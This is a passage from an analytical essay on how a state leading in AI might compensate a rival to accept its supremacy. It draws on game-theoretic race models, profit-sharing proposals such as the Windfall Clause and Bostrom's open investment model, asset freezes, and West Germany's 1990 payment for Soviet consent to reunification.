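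A careful leader can largely avoid the gamble by overpaying. In the table, offering 0.4 instead of 0.3 lowers its average payoff by only 0.03 and removes the risk of conflict. If it expected 0.3 or less from conflict, rather than 0.5, the safe offer would also give it the highest average payoff. The more a leader fears a reckless race or a war over AI, the less reason it has to risk a low offer. It could also raise its offer after a refusal, but a rival that expects this will refuse a first offer it would otherwise have accepted.

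### Rewarding a threat

Paying rivals according to the damage they could do gives them a reason to become more dangerous. In the model by Kennard and colleagues, side payments make the agreed policy independent of the states' relative power, but power still determines how much each state gets. A state that improves its prospects in a conflict can demand a larger payment.

Suppose the rival spends 0.04 on a programme of sabotage and rushed AI development that lowers the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. The rival now expects 0.4 from conflict instead of 0.3, so the leader must pay at least 0.4. If the leader would pay only the minimum with or without the programme, the programme leaves the rival 0.06 better off and the leader 0.1 worse off. The difference of 0.04 is the rival's spending on the programme, which the two states then agree not to use.

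Refusing to pay would not remove this incentive. The programme would improve the rival's prospects in a conflict by the same 0.1, so a rival that expected to fight would still build it. But payment also tempts states that have no real interest in AI supremacy, and would never fight for it, to start a threatening programme just to be paid to give it up. A leader that can't distinguish such a state from a genuine rival may end up paying both.

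The leader can limit the damage by settling early, before rivals have invested in threats, and by requiring them to stop expanding their programmes in return for the money. A rival that keeps its promises will not come back with a new threat. The leader could also vow to states that have not signed that it will pay nothing for programmes begun after a set date. If they believe the vow, most would have no reason to build a programme just to sell it. But if one built a dangerous programme anyway, the leader would have to keep its word and face a conflict that a payment could have prevented.

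## How large the payment would have to be

The leader has to pay at least the rival's reservation value, which is what the rival expects from refusing the deal. The figure used in the running example, 0.3 of the value of supremacy, was an assumption. The actual minimum could be a small fraction of that or much more, depending on how well the rival could do by catching up, sabotaging the leader's programme or attacking it openly, and on how much it fears losing everything.

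### Catching up, sabotage and attack

The rival's hopes of catching up depend on how far behind it is, which nobody can measure well. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of what AI can do are often wrong. IAPS notes that China has less computing power than the United States, but thinks it may turn to new designs that need less. IAPS also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, mention signs that the United States puts more emphasis on building the most advanced models, while China puts more on getting models widely used. If so, comparing the two countries' best models would overstate how far China is behind in benefiting from AI.

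In the running example, the rival's minimum price falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 drop in its chance of winning. A rival that gave itself a 0.3 chance rather than 0.4 would accept anything above 0.2. The rival may also not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, did not think China was yet determined to reach superintelligence first, so a leader that paid immediately might be paying for restraint it already had.

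A rival that can't catch up may try to stop the leader instead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied when a state would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A later version of their paper has the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables:

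- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work
- what they would cost
- whether conflict with the stronger rival looks inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands that it might make later

The rival can expect more from refusing a deal if an attack is likely to work or would bring it few losses, so the payment has to be larger. If the rival thinks the leader will bully it later, it will want compensation for that too.

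Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. This should reduce the payment needed to satisfy the rival, because the closer the rival came to catching up, the more it would have to fear an attack by the leader.

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put the danger much higher. They expect states to respond to any rival's bid for sole dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds their argument compelling but starts from a very different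 view of the dangers, and would rely on mutual restraint and assurance rather than threats of attack.

These estimates partly cover different things. Burdette and Demelash were judging the chance of war, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include much sabotage short of war. A government could easily think a cyberattack worth trying but a missile strike far too dangerous. The option of low-risk sabotage could therefore increase the payment required even if war is very unlikely.

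The leader can lower the price by making its programme harder to attack. The study that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. In an earlier example, covert sabotage had a 0.35 chance of success and was worth 0.33 to the rival. If better protection cut that chance to 0.3, sabotage would be worth only 0.28, and the price would fall back to the 0.3 that the rival expects from open conflict. But the rival might strike while the data centres are still exposed.

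Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter as much as the facts. According to the same study, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, observed a similar pattern in exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

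The price could therefore jump without any change in the technology. IAPS thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government has little reason to fear the American lead and might accept it for a small payment, though it would also see little point in a treaty. Convincing such a government that AI supremacy is possible might make it willing to negotiate, but also lead it to ask for far more. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous, so the same belief would also make the government more afraid of conflict, which would lower the price.

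### What a gamble on supremacy is worth

The rival's aversion to risk may matter more than its odds of winning. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with two powers that each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. They could instead agree to divide the 10,000.

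Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility. They value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Since 10,000 units is four tenfold increases above 1, an even chance of ending up with 10,000 or 1 is worth two tenfold increases, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power would therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100, although an equal split would give it 5,000.

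If the leader's chance of winning is p, it will accept 10^(4p) units instead of gambling, and the rival will accept 10^(4(1 − p)) units. When p is 95%, the leader will accept about 6,310 units (3.8 steps) and the rival about 1.6 units (0.2 steps).

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
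| 60% | 251 | 40 | 9,709 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The running example assumed instead that utility is linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much. At 60% odds, the leader's gamble is worth about 6,000 units and the rival's about 4,000, which together make up the whole prize, so the two sides can share only what they save by avoiding conflict. In the running example, that saving is 2,000 units, and the rival would accept no less than 3,000. With logarithmic utility, the rival would accept only 40 units at the same odds, even if conflict did no damage.

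This kind of caution also makes a deal easier to reach when the two sides disagree about their odds. In an earlier example, the leader put its chance at 0.8 and the rival put its own at 0.5, so no division could satisfy both. With logarithmic utility, the leader would want about 1,585 units and the rival 100, leaving more than 8,000 to divide. If both were equally overconfident, a deal would become impossible only if each put its own chance above about 92%.

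Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption about governments, and a leader carried away by the prospect of winning may not have it. A deal is still possible when the rival alone has logarithmic utility. If the leader has a 60% chance of winning and linear utility, it would want about 6,000 units and the rival about 40, leaving roughly 3,960 to divide between them.

Each power holds 10 units today. At even odds, the rival wants 100 units, ten times everything the leader owns, so the leader can't pay in advance and has to promise the payment out of the future prize. Once the leader's chance of winning passes 75%, the rival will accept less than the 10 units it already has, so a promise to let it keep them would be enough if the rival believed it.

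The rival's ability to sabotage the leader sets a minimum for this price. Suppose the rival could keep both powers at 10 units indefinitely by disrupting the leader's work. With only a 5% chance of winning the race, it would much rather do that than accept 1.6 units, so its price would rise to 10. Even if sabotage had only a 50% chance of working, and left the rival with 1 unit when it failed, the attempt would be worth about 3.2 units. The price for a rival that is far behind therefore depends mainly on how well it can disrupt the leader, because it has little hope of winning the race.

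### Why the gain shrinks with time

A deal offers less to share as it becomes clearer who will win. At even odds, 9,800 units are left after both sides have received their minimum, but when the leader has a 99% chance of winning, only 879 are left. Forethought argues that both sides should expect the gain to shrink whatever the odds are today. If they are estimating the leader's chance sensibly, they can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, because they would already have adjusted for that. But the gain falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even by the same amount.

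Suppose the leader's chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 95% or 65% next year. The gain from a deal is about 8,409 units today. Next year it will be 3,689 or 9,577, an average of about 6,633.

The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the gain equally, a deal today gives the leader about 5,789 units and the rival 4,211. A deal next year would give the leader either about 8,154 or 5,186 units, a gamble it values about as much as a certain 6,503. The rival would get either 1,846 or 4,814, which it values only about as much as a certain 2,981.

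The rival can solve this by asking for less. If it accepts 3,300 today and leaves the leader 6,700, both do better than they would by waiting. Forethought describes this concession as a side payment from the weaker side to the stronger, whereas the leader is usually pictured as the one paying. A rival that holds out for better terms may therefore be making a mistake, unless it has good reason to think the leader overestimates its own odds.

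Settling early is risky because governments would be dividing a prize they hardly understand. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold theirs for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. A frightened rival could likewise sell its claim on the future for too little. Its later governments might then regard the treaty as a swindle and look for a way out, so a leader that wants the deal to last has some reason to pay more than the minimum.

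### Wealth or standing

These calculations assume that each state cares only about its own resources. A state may also care how its resources compare with its rival's, either for prestige or because a much stronger rival could coerce it. The payment required would then be very different.

The table shows the least the rival would accept and the most the leader would let it have. It uses the same scale of tenfold steps, but each state now multiplies the other's steps by a weight and subtracts the result from its own. A weight of zero gives Forethought's original example. With a weight of one, a state cares only about the ratio between its resources and the other's.

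| Weight on the other side's resources | Even odds: rival's minimum | Even odds: leader's maximum | Leader at 95%: rival's minimum | Leader at 95%: leader's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 0.5 | 951 | 9,049 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At even odds, a moderate concern with standing raises the payment the rival would require but still leaves a wide range of payments that both sides would accept. At 95% it almost eliminates that range, mainly because the leader would offer much less. Raising the rival from 1 unit to 10 would use hardly any of the leader's resources, but it would remove much of the leader's superiority.

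If both states care only about the ratio of their resources, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and no payment can make both better off. Avoiding war may not make them better off either, because a war that destroyed half of each side's resources would leave the ratio unchanged.

Governments presumably care about both their wealth and their standing relative to rivals. Almost any government would rather be second in a rich world than first in a ruined one, but it also has to worry about what a stronger state might do to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the winner's advantage as depending partly on how hostile the states are, since losing to a hostile winner could mean subordination. If governments care about standing mainly out of fear, a believable promise of safety would reduce the payment needed, and so would a nuclear arsenal that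 already protects the rival. Neither would help much if the main reason is pride.

The form of the payment matters too. A leader concerned about its superiority would rather pay for hospitals and pensions than for anything that strengthens the rival's army. The rival may want the opposite, because military strength would help it make the leader keep its word. Even a payment for hospitals frees money that the rival can spend on weapons, so a leader that cares a great deal about its superiority will hesitate over any large transfer.

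### Paying whoever comes second

While either state could still win the race, both could agree that the winner will compensate the loser. Models by economists and game theorists show how a better payoff for the loser would change behaviour during the race.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two states each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of risks such as accidents, misuse or war. A careful state beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating is better, whatever the other state does, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

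Suppose A is 90, B is 10, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The left side is 0.2 times 80, or 16, which is more than the cost, so both states accelerate. Each can then expect 40, when it could expect 50 if both were careful. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 15, the payoffs become 75 and 25, and the left side falls to 10, equal to the cost. With any larger payment, neither state gains by accelerating if the other is careful. Each unit paid narrows the gap between winning and losing by two units, because the winner loses one and the loser gains one.

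This makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each state will still want to accelerate if it expects the other to. Payment turns the race into a problem of trust, and the states would still need some way to check on each other.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the states earn something from AI along the way. A payment could then reward restraint in every round, and it could be much smaller while AGI still looks distant. With the original payoffs of 90 and 10, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in a given round, a state would have to earn about 0.67 more per round from careful development than from accelerating. With a 50% chance, it would have to earn 6 more.

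*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the last stage of a race, when a state must decide whether to deploy its AI before its rival does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces value V, of which the follower receives a share S and the leader receives the rest. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe and each loses D.

The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. Each state wants to go first if it expects more from leading than from following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does not discourage the race. The states race once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π].

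The next table assumes that deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a catastrophe would cost each state 100.

| Follower's share | States race once AI is worth | Leader gains on average once AI is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | Never | 75 |

If the follower gets none of the benefits, both states will rush to deploy an AI worth 20, even though whichever deploys it should expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It disappears when the follower's share reaches 40%. The share needed moves closer to an equal split as the technology becomes more dangerous, and would be about 49% if the catastrophe did ten times as much damage.

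Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. In Abraham and colleagues' model it can, because two careful states avoid the risk altogether. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the danger is the same whoever deploys first, so waiting offers no protection. Tan also expects inspections to calm the states early on but to cause panic near the end, when the slower state learns from them that it is about to lose. A guaranteed share would make that moment less dangerous.

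A share of 40% is far more than the 1% (100 units out of 10,000) in Forethought's example. The main reason is that Tan's states are risk-neutral, so they won't give up a chance of winning in exchange for safety. They are also evenly matched, and the payment has to remove the temptation to go first, which is harder than offering a state more than it expects from conflict. A rival that is cautious or well behind should accept much less.

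The state in second place may be harder to restrain than the leader. The model by Roussel and colleagues includes situations where the frontrunner would rather pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. They find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause stable at lower levels of danger, which they illustrate by reducing that advantage from 1, where the winner takes everything, to 0.7. But the laggard has to value the payment more than its small chance of winning, and a government convinced that it can still overtake will value that chance highly.

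A state that distrusts its rival's safety standards is also harder to pay off. In Tan's model, a state that considers its own AI safer than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, because it thinks this would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, with the same costs as before, that each state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. If AI is worth 100 and the states have agreed to split it equally, each still expects 10 from leading and 5 from following. To make the rival wait, the leader would have to offer it more than half of the value or convince it that the leader's AI is as safe as its own.

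## Promising rivals a share of AI wealth

A leader that can't afford to pay a rival today could promise it part of the wealth that AI will create. Researchers have proposed several ways of giving foreigners a share. Most of these proposals were designed for poorer countries or humanity in general, rather than for a rival state that might otherwise race or attack.

### Computing power, access or money

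*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three ways to share the benefits of AI. A country or company can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can also share access to finished systems, or share the profits.

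The report is mostly about low- and middle-income countries, but it also covers the strategic interests of the states that lead in AI. In a summary also called *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention that a country that expects a share of the benefits may think it has less to lose by coming second, a motive that applies directly to a rival.

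If the leader shares advanced chips in return for acceptance of its lead, the rival can use them to keep racing and close the gap. The leader could instead offer computing time over the internet, or a place in a shared pool modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But a provider can reduce or cut off an online service or access to a finished AI system, so the forms of sharing that are safest for the leader are the least dependable for the rival.

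Money is more flexible. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend it on AI or anything else, and may value it more than services worth the same amount. A government could raise it simply by taxing AI companies and increasing its foreign aid. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income, and that aid was for poor countries, which voters find easier to support than adversaries.

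According to Clare and colleagues, however, people associated with the Trump administration have stressed the value of spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. That argument supports sharing with countries that might otherwise turn to China, but hardly with China itself.

### A company's promise to give away its profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed proposal for sharing profits. An AI company would sign a binding promise, well before it became enormously rich, to donate part of any extraordinary profits. The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with profits measured as a share of world economic output. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Apple's profits in 2018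 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

In the paper's example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is forecast to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

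A rival would get only part of this. The last column below assumes that the money is divided equally among the world's people and that the rival has a sixth of the population, roughly China's share.

| Company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of profits it gives away | Share of profits that reaches the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| 1.9% (the $5 trillion case) | 9.8% | 1.6% |
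| 10% | 18% | 3% |
| 50% | 44% | 7% |

In the running example, the rival wanted at least 30% of the value of AI supremacy. Even a company that earned half the world's output would pay far less than that under the schedule, and its profits might be only part of what supremacy is worth. The schedule could still offer enough for a very cautious rival that would accept 1% of the value of supremacy, as in Forethought's example, if the company's profits made up most of that value.

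The promise is also worth much less before anyone knows whether the windfall will arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of earning those profits by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year. Discounted at 10% a year, the whole commitment costs the company about $649 million today. They present this as good news, because a company might sign a promise that cheap. But a rival that used the same odds and discount rate would value its sixth at only about $108 million. A rival that thought the chance was 50% would value it at $5.4 billion, which is still little compared with the cost of a national AI programme. The promise would become valuable to the rival as the windfall drew nearer, but a company would also become reluctant to sign it then.

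The rival wouldn't be a party to the contract either. The company would owe the money to a distributor, an organisation that receives the donations and passes them on. The rival would depend on someone else to enforce the promise unless its government was a distributor or the contract gave it the right to sue.

*The Windfall Clause* focuses its legal analysis on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there may make reasonable donations, and the courts have treated the 10% limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide to what is reasonable. A large windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it, as it would judge stock options that later became worth billions. They leave open which country's law should govern the contract. They also admit that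 a company owing such sums would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might be able to undermine enforcement.

Voluntary limits on profit have already proved fragile. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. By early 2025, as Dennis and colleagues noted, it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. It did so when it restructured later that year, before the cap had cost anyone much.

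A recipient can have reasons to refuse such a gift. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had made. A rival government that had told its public that American AI was nothing special might refuse a cheque from an American AI company for the same reason.

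### Shares in the leading company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies should develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy their shares. His main example is a single American company in which foreign governments, including strategic rivals, may invest, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. A rival with a large stake would profit from the leader's success and have some say in how the company used its technology.

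Bostrom calls the model ["basically the status quo"] because investors around the world can already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and many suppliers of AI hardware. He also says his conviction in the proposal isn't very high, and that he worked it out mainly so people could compare it with the alternatives.

Selling shares to a rival is an odd kind of side payment because the rival pays first. If the price is fair, the rival earns on average only the normal return on a risky investment, so the leader would have to discount the shares or give them away for the offer to count as a payment. But even at full price, the shares insure the rival against losing, because they are worth most if the leader wins. This matters a great deal to a rival that fears ending up with nothing.

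The insurance may not persuade the rival to stop racing if the rival keeps its claim either way. In Forethought's example, an even chance of winning 10,000 units was worth only a certain 100 to each power. Suppose the rival has an unconditional claim to 20% of the leader's winnings. If it steps back, it gets 2,000 units. If it races, it gets 10,000 when it wins and about 2,000 when it loses, a gamble it values as much as a certain 4,470, so it will keep racing. If racing forfeits the claim, the gamble is again worth only 100, so the rival will step back and take the 2,000.

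The leader should therefore attach the condition to the profits. Bostrom's illustration attaches it to voting power instead. Anyone in the world might be able to buy ordinary shares, with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. A rival that rejected the framework would lose influence but could keep most of the financial benefit.

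Bostrom accepts that share ownership is at present ["certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts"]. He thinks it might reduce the urgency or scale of those efforts, and could be decisive if everyone came to see the race itself as extremely dangerous. Even unconditional shares could make a race less reckless, as compensating the loser does, but this falls short of getting rivals to accept the leader's position.

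Shares can also go to individuals. Bostrom wants political and business elites in many countries to invest, so that they have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. They would also have less reason to block a deal. But the plan could backfire, because an official in Beijing who owned a fortune in American AI shares would be an easy target for the deal's opponents.

### Funds that hold shares for everyone

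A public fund could own the shares instead and pay out the income. Dennis and colleagues discuss a global fund, financed by AI companies and the leading AI states, that would make development grants. They also suggest an international version of an earlier proposal, the AI Growth Bond, in which a public body buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends across countries. The dividends would grow with the AI industry, and so presumably with the disruption it caused.

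O'Keefe and colleagues had already considered a similar fund that would also give its members, who might include everyone in the world, votes in AI companies. They doubted that it could buy enough shares. Companies commonly defend themselves against buyers who acquire as little as 10–15%, and the founders of some, such as Alphabet, keep control through special shares. If the United States took the shares by law, it might have to compensate the owners.

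For a rival, the advantage of a fund is that the leader could stop paying only by breaking its promise to many countries at once. But a fund for the whole world would pay most of its money to countries that were never going to race, leaving less for the rival. If a rival with a sixth of the world's people needed 30% of the leader's gains, equal payments per person could not satisfy it even if the leader gave away all its gains. To satisfy the rival, the fund would have to pay the most dangerous country more per person than the poorest one, which supporters of development aid would find hard to accept.

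| Instrument | Who owes whom | What triggers payment | Governing law | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power or access to AI | A state or company owes a service to foreign users | The terms of the agreement | A contract or treaty | Mainly poorer countries |
| Foreign aid from taxes on AI | The donor's government, usually without an enforceable debt | A decision in its budget | The donor's own law | Poorer countries |
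| Windfall Clause | The company owes a distributor | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Left open | Humanity in general |
| Open Global Investment | The company owes its shareholders | A declared dividend | The law of the company's home country | Investors everywhere, including rivals |
| Global fund or AI Growth Bond | The fund owes its beneficiaries | Contributions or dividends | Not settled | Mainly poorer countries |

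### What the leader's government could take back

In most of these arrangements, a company or a fund makes the promise, but the leader's government can undo it. Suppose a rival owns 20% of a company that earns $5 trillion a year and pays it all out, giving the rival $1 trillion a year. If the government imposes an additional 50% tax on the company's profits, the rival's income falls to $500 billion. If the company then doubles its share count by giving new shares to the government for free, the rival keeps all its shares, but its stake falls to 10% and its income to $250 billion, a quarter of the original payment.

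A private contract can't override a tax, and *The Windfall Clause* tentatively recommends that a suitable tax should be able to replace the company's obligation, though O'Keefe and colleagues would not want a badly designed national tax to displace a working global scheme. They also suggest that companies could meet their obligations in shares rather than cash, partly because a company could still raise money by selling new shares with a better claim to the windfall. A rival that had accepted the original shares would then rank behind the new shareholders.

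Bostrom takes the danger of expropriation seriously. The American government can already block foreign stakes on security grounds, cap them, or restrict their voting and information rights. He expects an immensely rich company that employs few people and is blamed for mass unemployment to be a tempting political target. His remedies include public pledges, treaties that protect foreign investors, and data centres in several countries, which the hosts could seize if the United States broke its word. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence and thinks governance may need to change fundamentally after that, which could leave a rival unsure whether its shares would survive.

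Another problem, which no shareholder protection would solve, is that the company's profits could be a poor measure of what the leader gains. If the leader's government used AI to build an unbeatable army and paid the company a modest fee, the rival would receive only its share of that fee.

Governments can freeze a rival's foreign wealth, as they did with Russia's central bank reserves. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies blocked about $300 billion, roughly half of the reserves. Most of it was in Europe, much of that at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. Russia remained the legal owner but could no longer use the money. In 2024 the G7 countries went further and agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on the blocked assets.

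After the sanctions of 2014, Russia had tried to protect itself by moving much of its wealth out of dollars. Some of it went into euros, which gave no protection once Europe joined the freeze. The allies couldn't reach the gold Russia kept at home or its holdings in Chinese currency. A rival that spread its AI wealth among the leader's allies would be making the same mistake Russia made with euros.

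In the running example, a promised payment of 0.4 is worth only 0.3 to a rival that sees a 25% chance of losing it all, so the rival has no reason to prefer the deal to conflict. If the rival expected to lose half the payment, as Russia lost half its reserves, the leader would have to promise at least 0.6 for the deal to be worth 0.3 to the rival. A leader that intended to pay in full would refuse, because it would rather fight than pay more than 0.5.

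A rival that keeps its side of a bargain probably faces less risk than Russia did, since Russia's assets were frozen in response to an invasion. But the leader and its allies would decide whether the rival had broken the deal and forfeited its remaining instalments. The leader also can't count on the threat of a freeze to keep the peace. Russia invaded while hundreds of billions of dollars of its assets were within its opponents' reach, though it may not have expected them to go so far.

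### How West Germany paid for Soviet consent

A direct payment from one government to another avoids some of these problems. West Germany made one in 1990, when it needed Soviet consent to absorb East Germany and keep the united country in NATO. The Soviet Union had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and legal rights over Germany's future as one of the four victors of the Second World War, and it was running out of money.

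In May 1990 the Soviet government asked for credit, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl's adviser Horst Teltschik flew secretly to Moscow with two leading German bankers. West Germany then made its first large payment by guaranteeing a bank loan of 5 billion Deutschmarks (DM), and Kohl made clear that he expected Soviet help in settling the German question. In mid-July the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO and that Soviet troops would leave within three to four years. Germany would limit its armed forces to 370,000.

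They had still not agreed on the cost of the withdrawal. On 7 September, five days before the final treaty was due to be signed, Kohl offered DM 8 billion by telephone. Gorbachev told him this would lead to a dead end. On 10 September Kohl raised his offer to between DM 11 billion and DM 12 billion, Gorbachev held out for more, and they settled on DM 12 billion plus an interest-free loan of DM 3 billion. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 12 September.

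That treaty required Soviet troops to leave by the end of 1994 and barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from being stationed in the former East Germany. The two governments covered the money in a separate agreement on 9 October. Of the DM 12 billion, 7.8 billion was for housing for the returning soldiers, 3 billion for the cost of keeping the troops in Germany until they left, 1 billion for transport and 0.2 billion for retraining.

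Germany united on 3 October 1990, months before the Soviet parliament ratified the treaty. Each side could still hold something back, however, because the troops were to leave and the money was to arrive over the next four years. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia took over the withdrawal and Germany kept paying. In December 1992 Germany promised another DM 550 million to bring the deadline forward by four months, and the last troops left on 31 August 1994.

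The price was low for what Germany got. Including the guaranteed loan, the main package came to DM 20 billion, less than 1% of West Germany's annual output, and DM 8 billion of it was credit. An AI leader would probably find such a deal harder to reach. The Soviet Union was short of cash and had little hope of keeping East Germany, and its nuclear arsenal let it give way without risking its survival. West Germany could already afford the payment and didn't have to fund it from gains it had yet to make.

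In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward if a united Germany stayed in the alliance, but this was never put in writing. Historians still disagree about whether it was a promise and whether it covered anything beyond East Germany. The treaty did not limit NATO membership for other countries, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999. Russian leaders have complained of a broken promise ever since, though nobody disputes that Germany paid the money.

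## Security guarantees, territory and a share of control

In 1990 Gorbachev got money but no written promise about how far NATO might expand. A state that accepted another's AI supremacy would have even more reason to want such promises, because money is of little use to a government that the leading state could later overthrow. The leading state may therefore have to offer things that directly affect the rival's safety or standing in the world.

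### What a guarantee would have to cover

A leader in AI could promise to defend a small country against its neighbours, but a major rival would mostly want protection from the leader itself. Patell and Guest call the worst outcome "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They mention new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations as possible means. A narrowly worded promise could fail to rule out many of these.

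| What the rival fears | Narrow promise | What the leader could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Not to invade or bomb | Shut down its power grid or banks with cyberattacks |
| Loss of its nuclear deterrent | Not to strike its missiles and submarines | Build defences that could stop them all |
| Subversion | Not to overthrow its government by force | Spread propaganda or fund an uprising |

Past guarantees have had similar gaps. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba. The United States never invaded, but the CIA kept sponsoring sabotage there and plotting to kill Fidel Castro.

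The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 dealt with the second row of the table. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build very few missile defences, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. Thirty years later the United States withdrew, after giving the required six months' notice, because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear states. An AI leader could have the same reason for building defences, and its rival would worry that those defences would grow. The leader would also have to limit its ability to find submarines and disrupt military communications, which the treaty never covered.

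Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would make this promise official doctrine, be open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. The two states could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

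Mazarr doesn't think the two states trust each other enough for promises alone to work. He relies more on resilience, including protecting data centres and keeping the ability to retaliate, so that neither state could expect to get away with a first strike. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls far behind.

Mazarr's plan is for two states that stay roughly equal. He expects advanced AI to arrive in many steps and at different speeds in different fields, without any moment when one state could dominate the rest. If so, the rival never has to accept AI supremacy. Otherwise, the rival needs a promise that will hold after it has lost the ability to retaliate, and the plan doesn't provide one. Mazarr's pledge could still help before the rival loses that ability, because it would protect the leader's data centres while the two sides negotiate.

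### When states believe a promise of restraint

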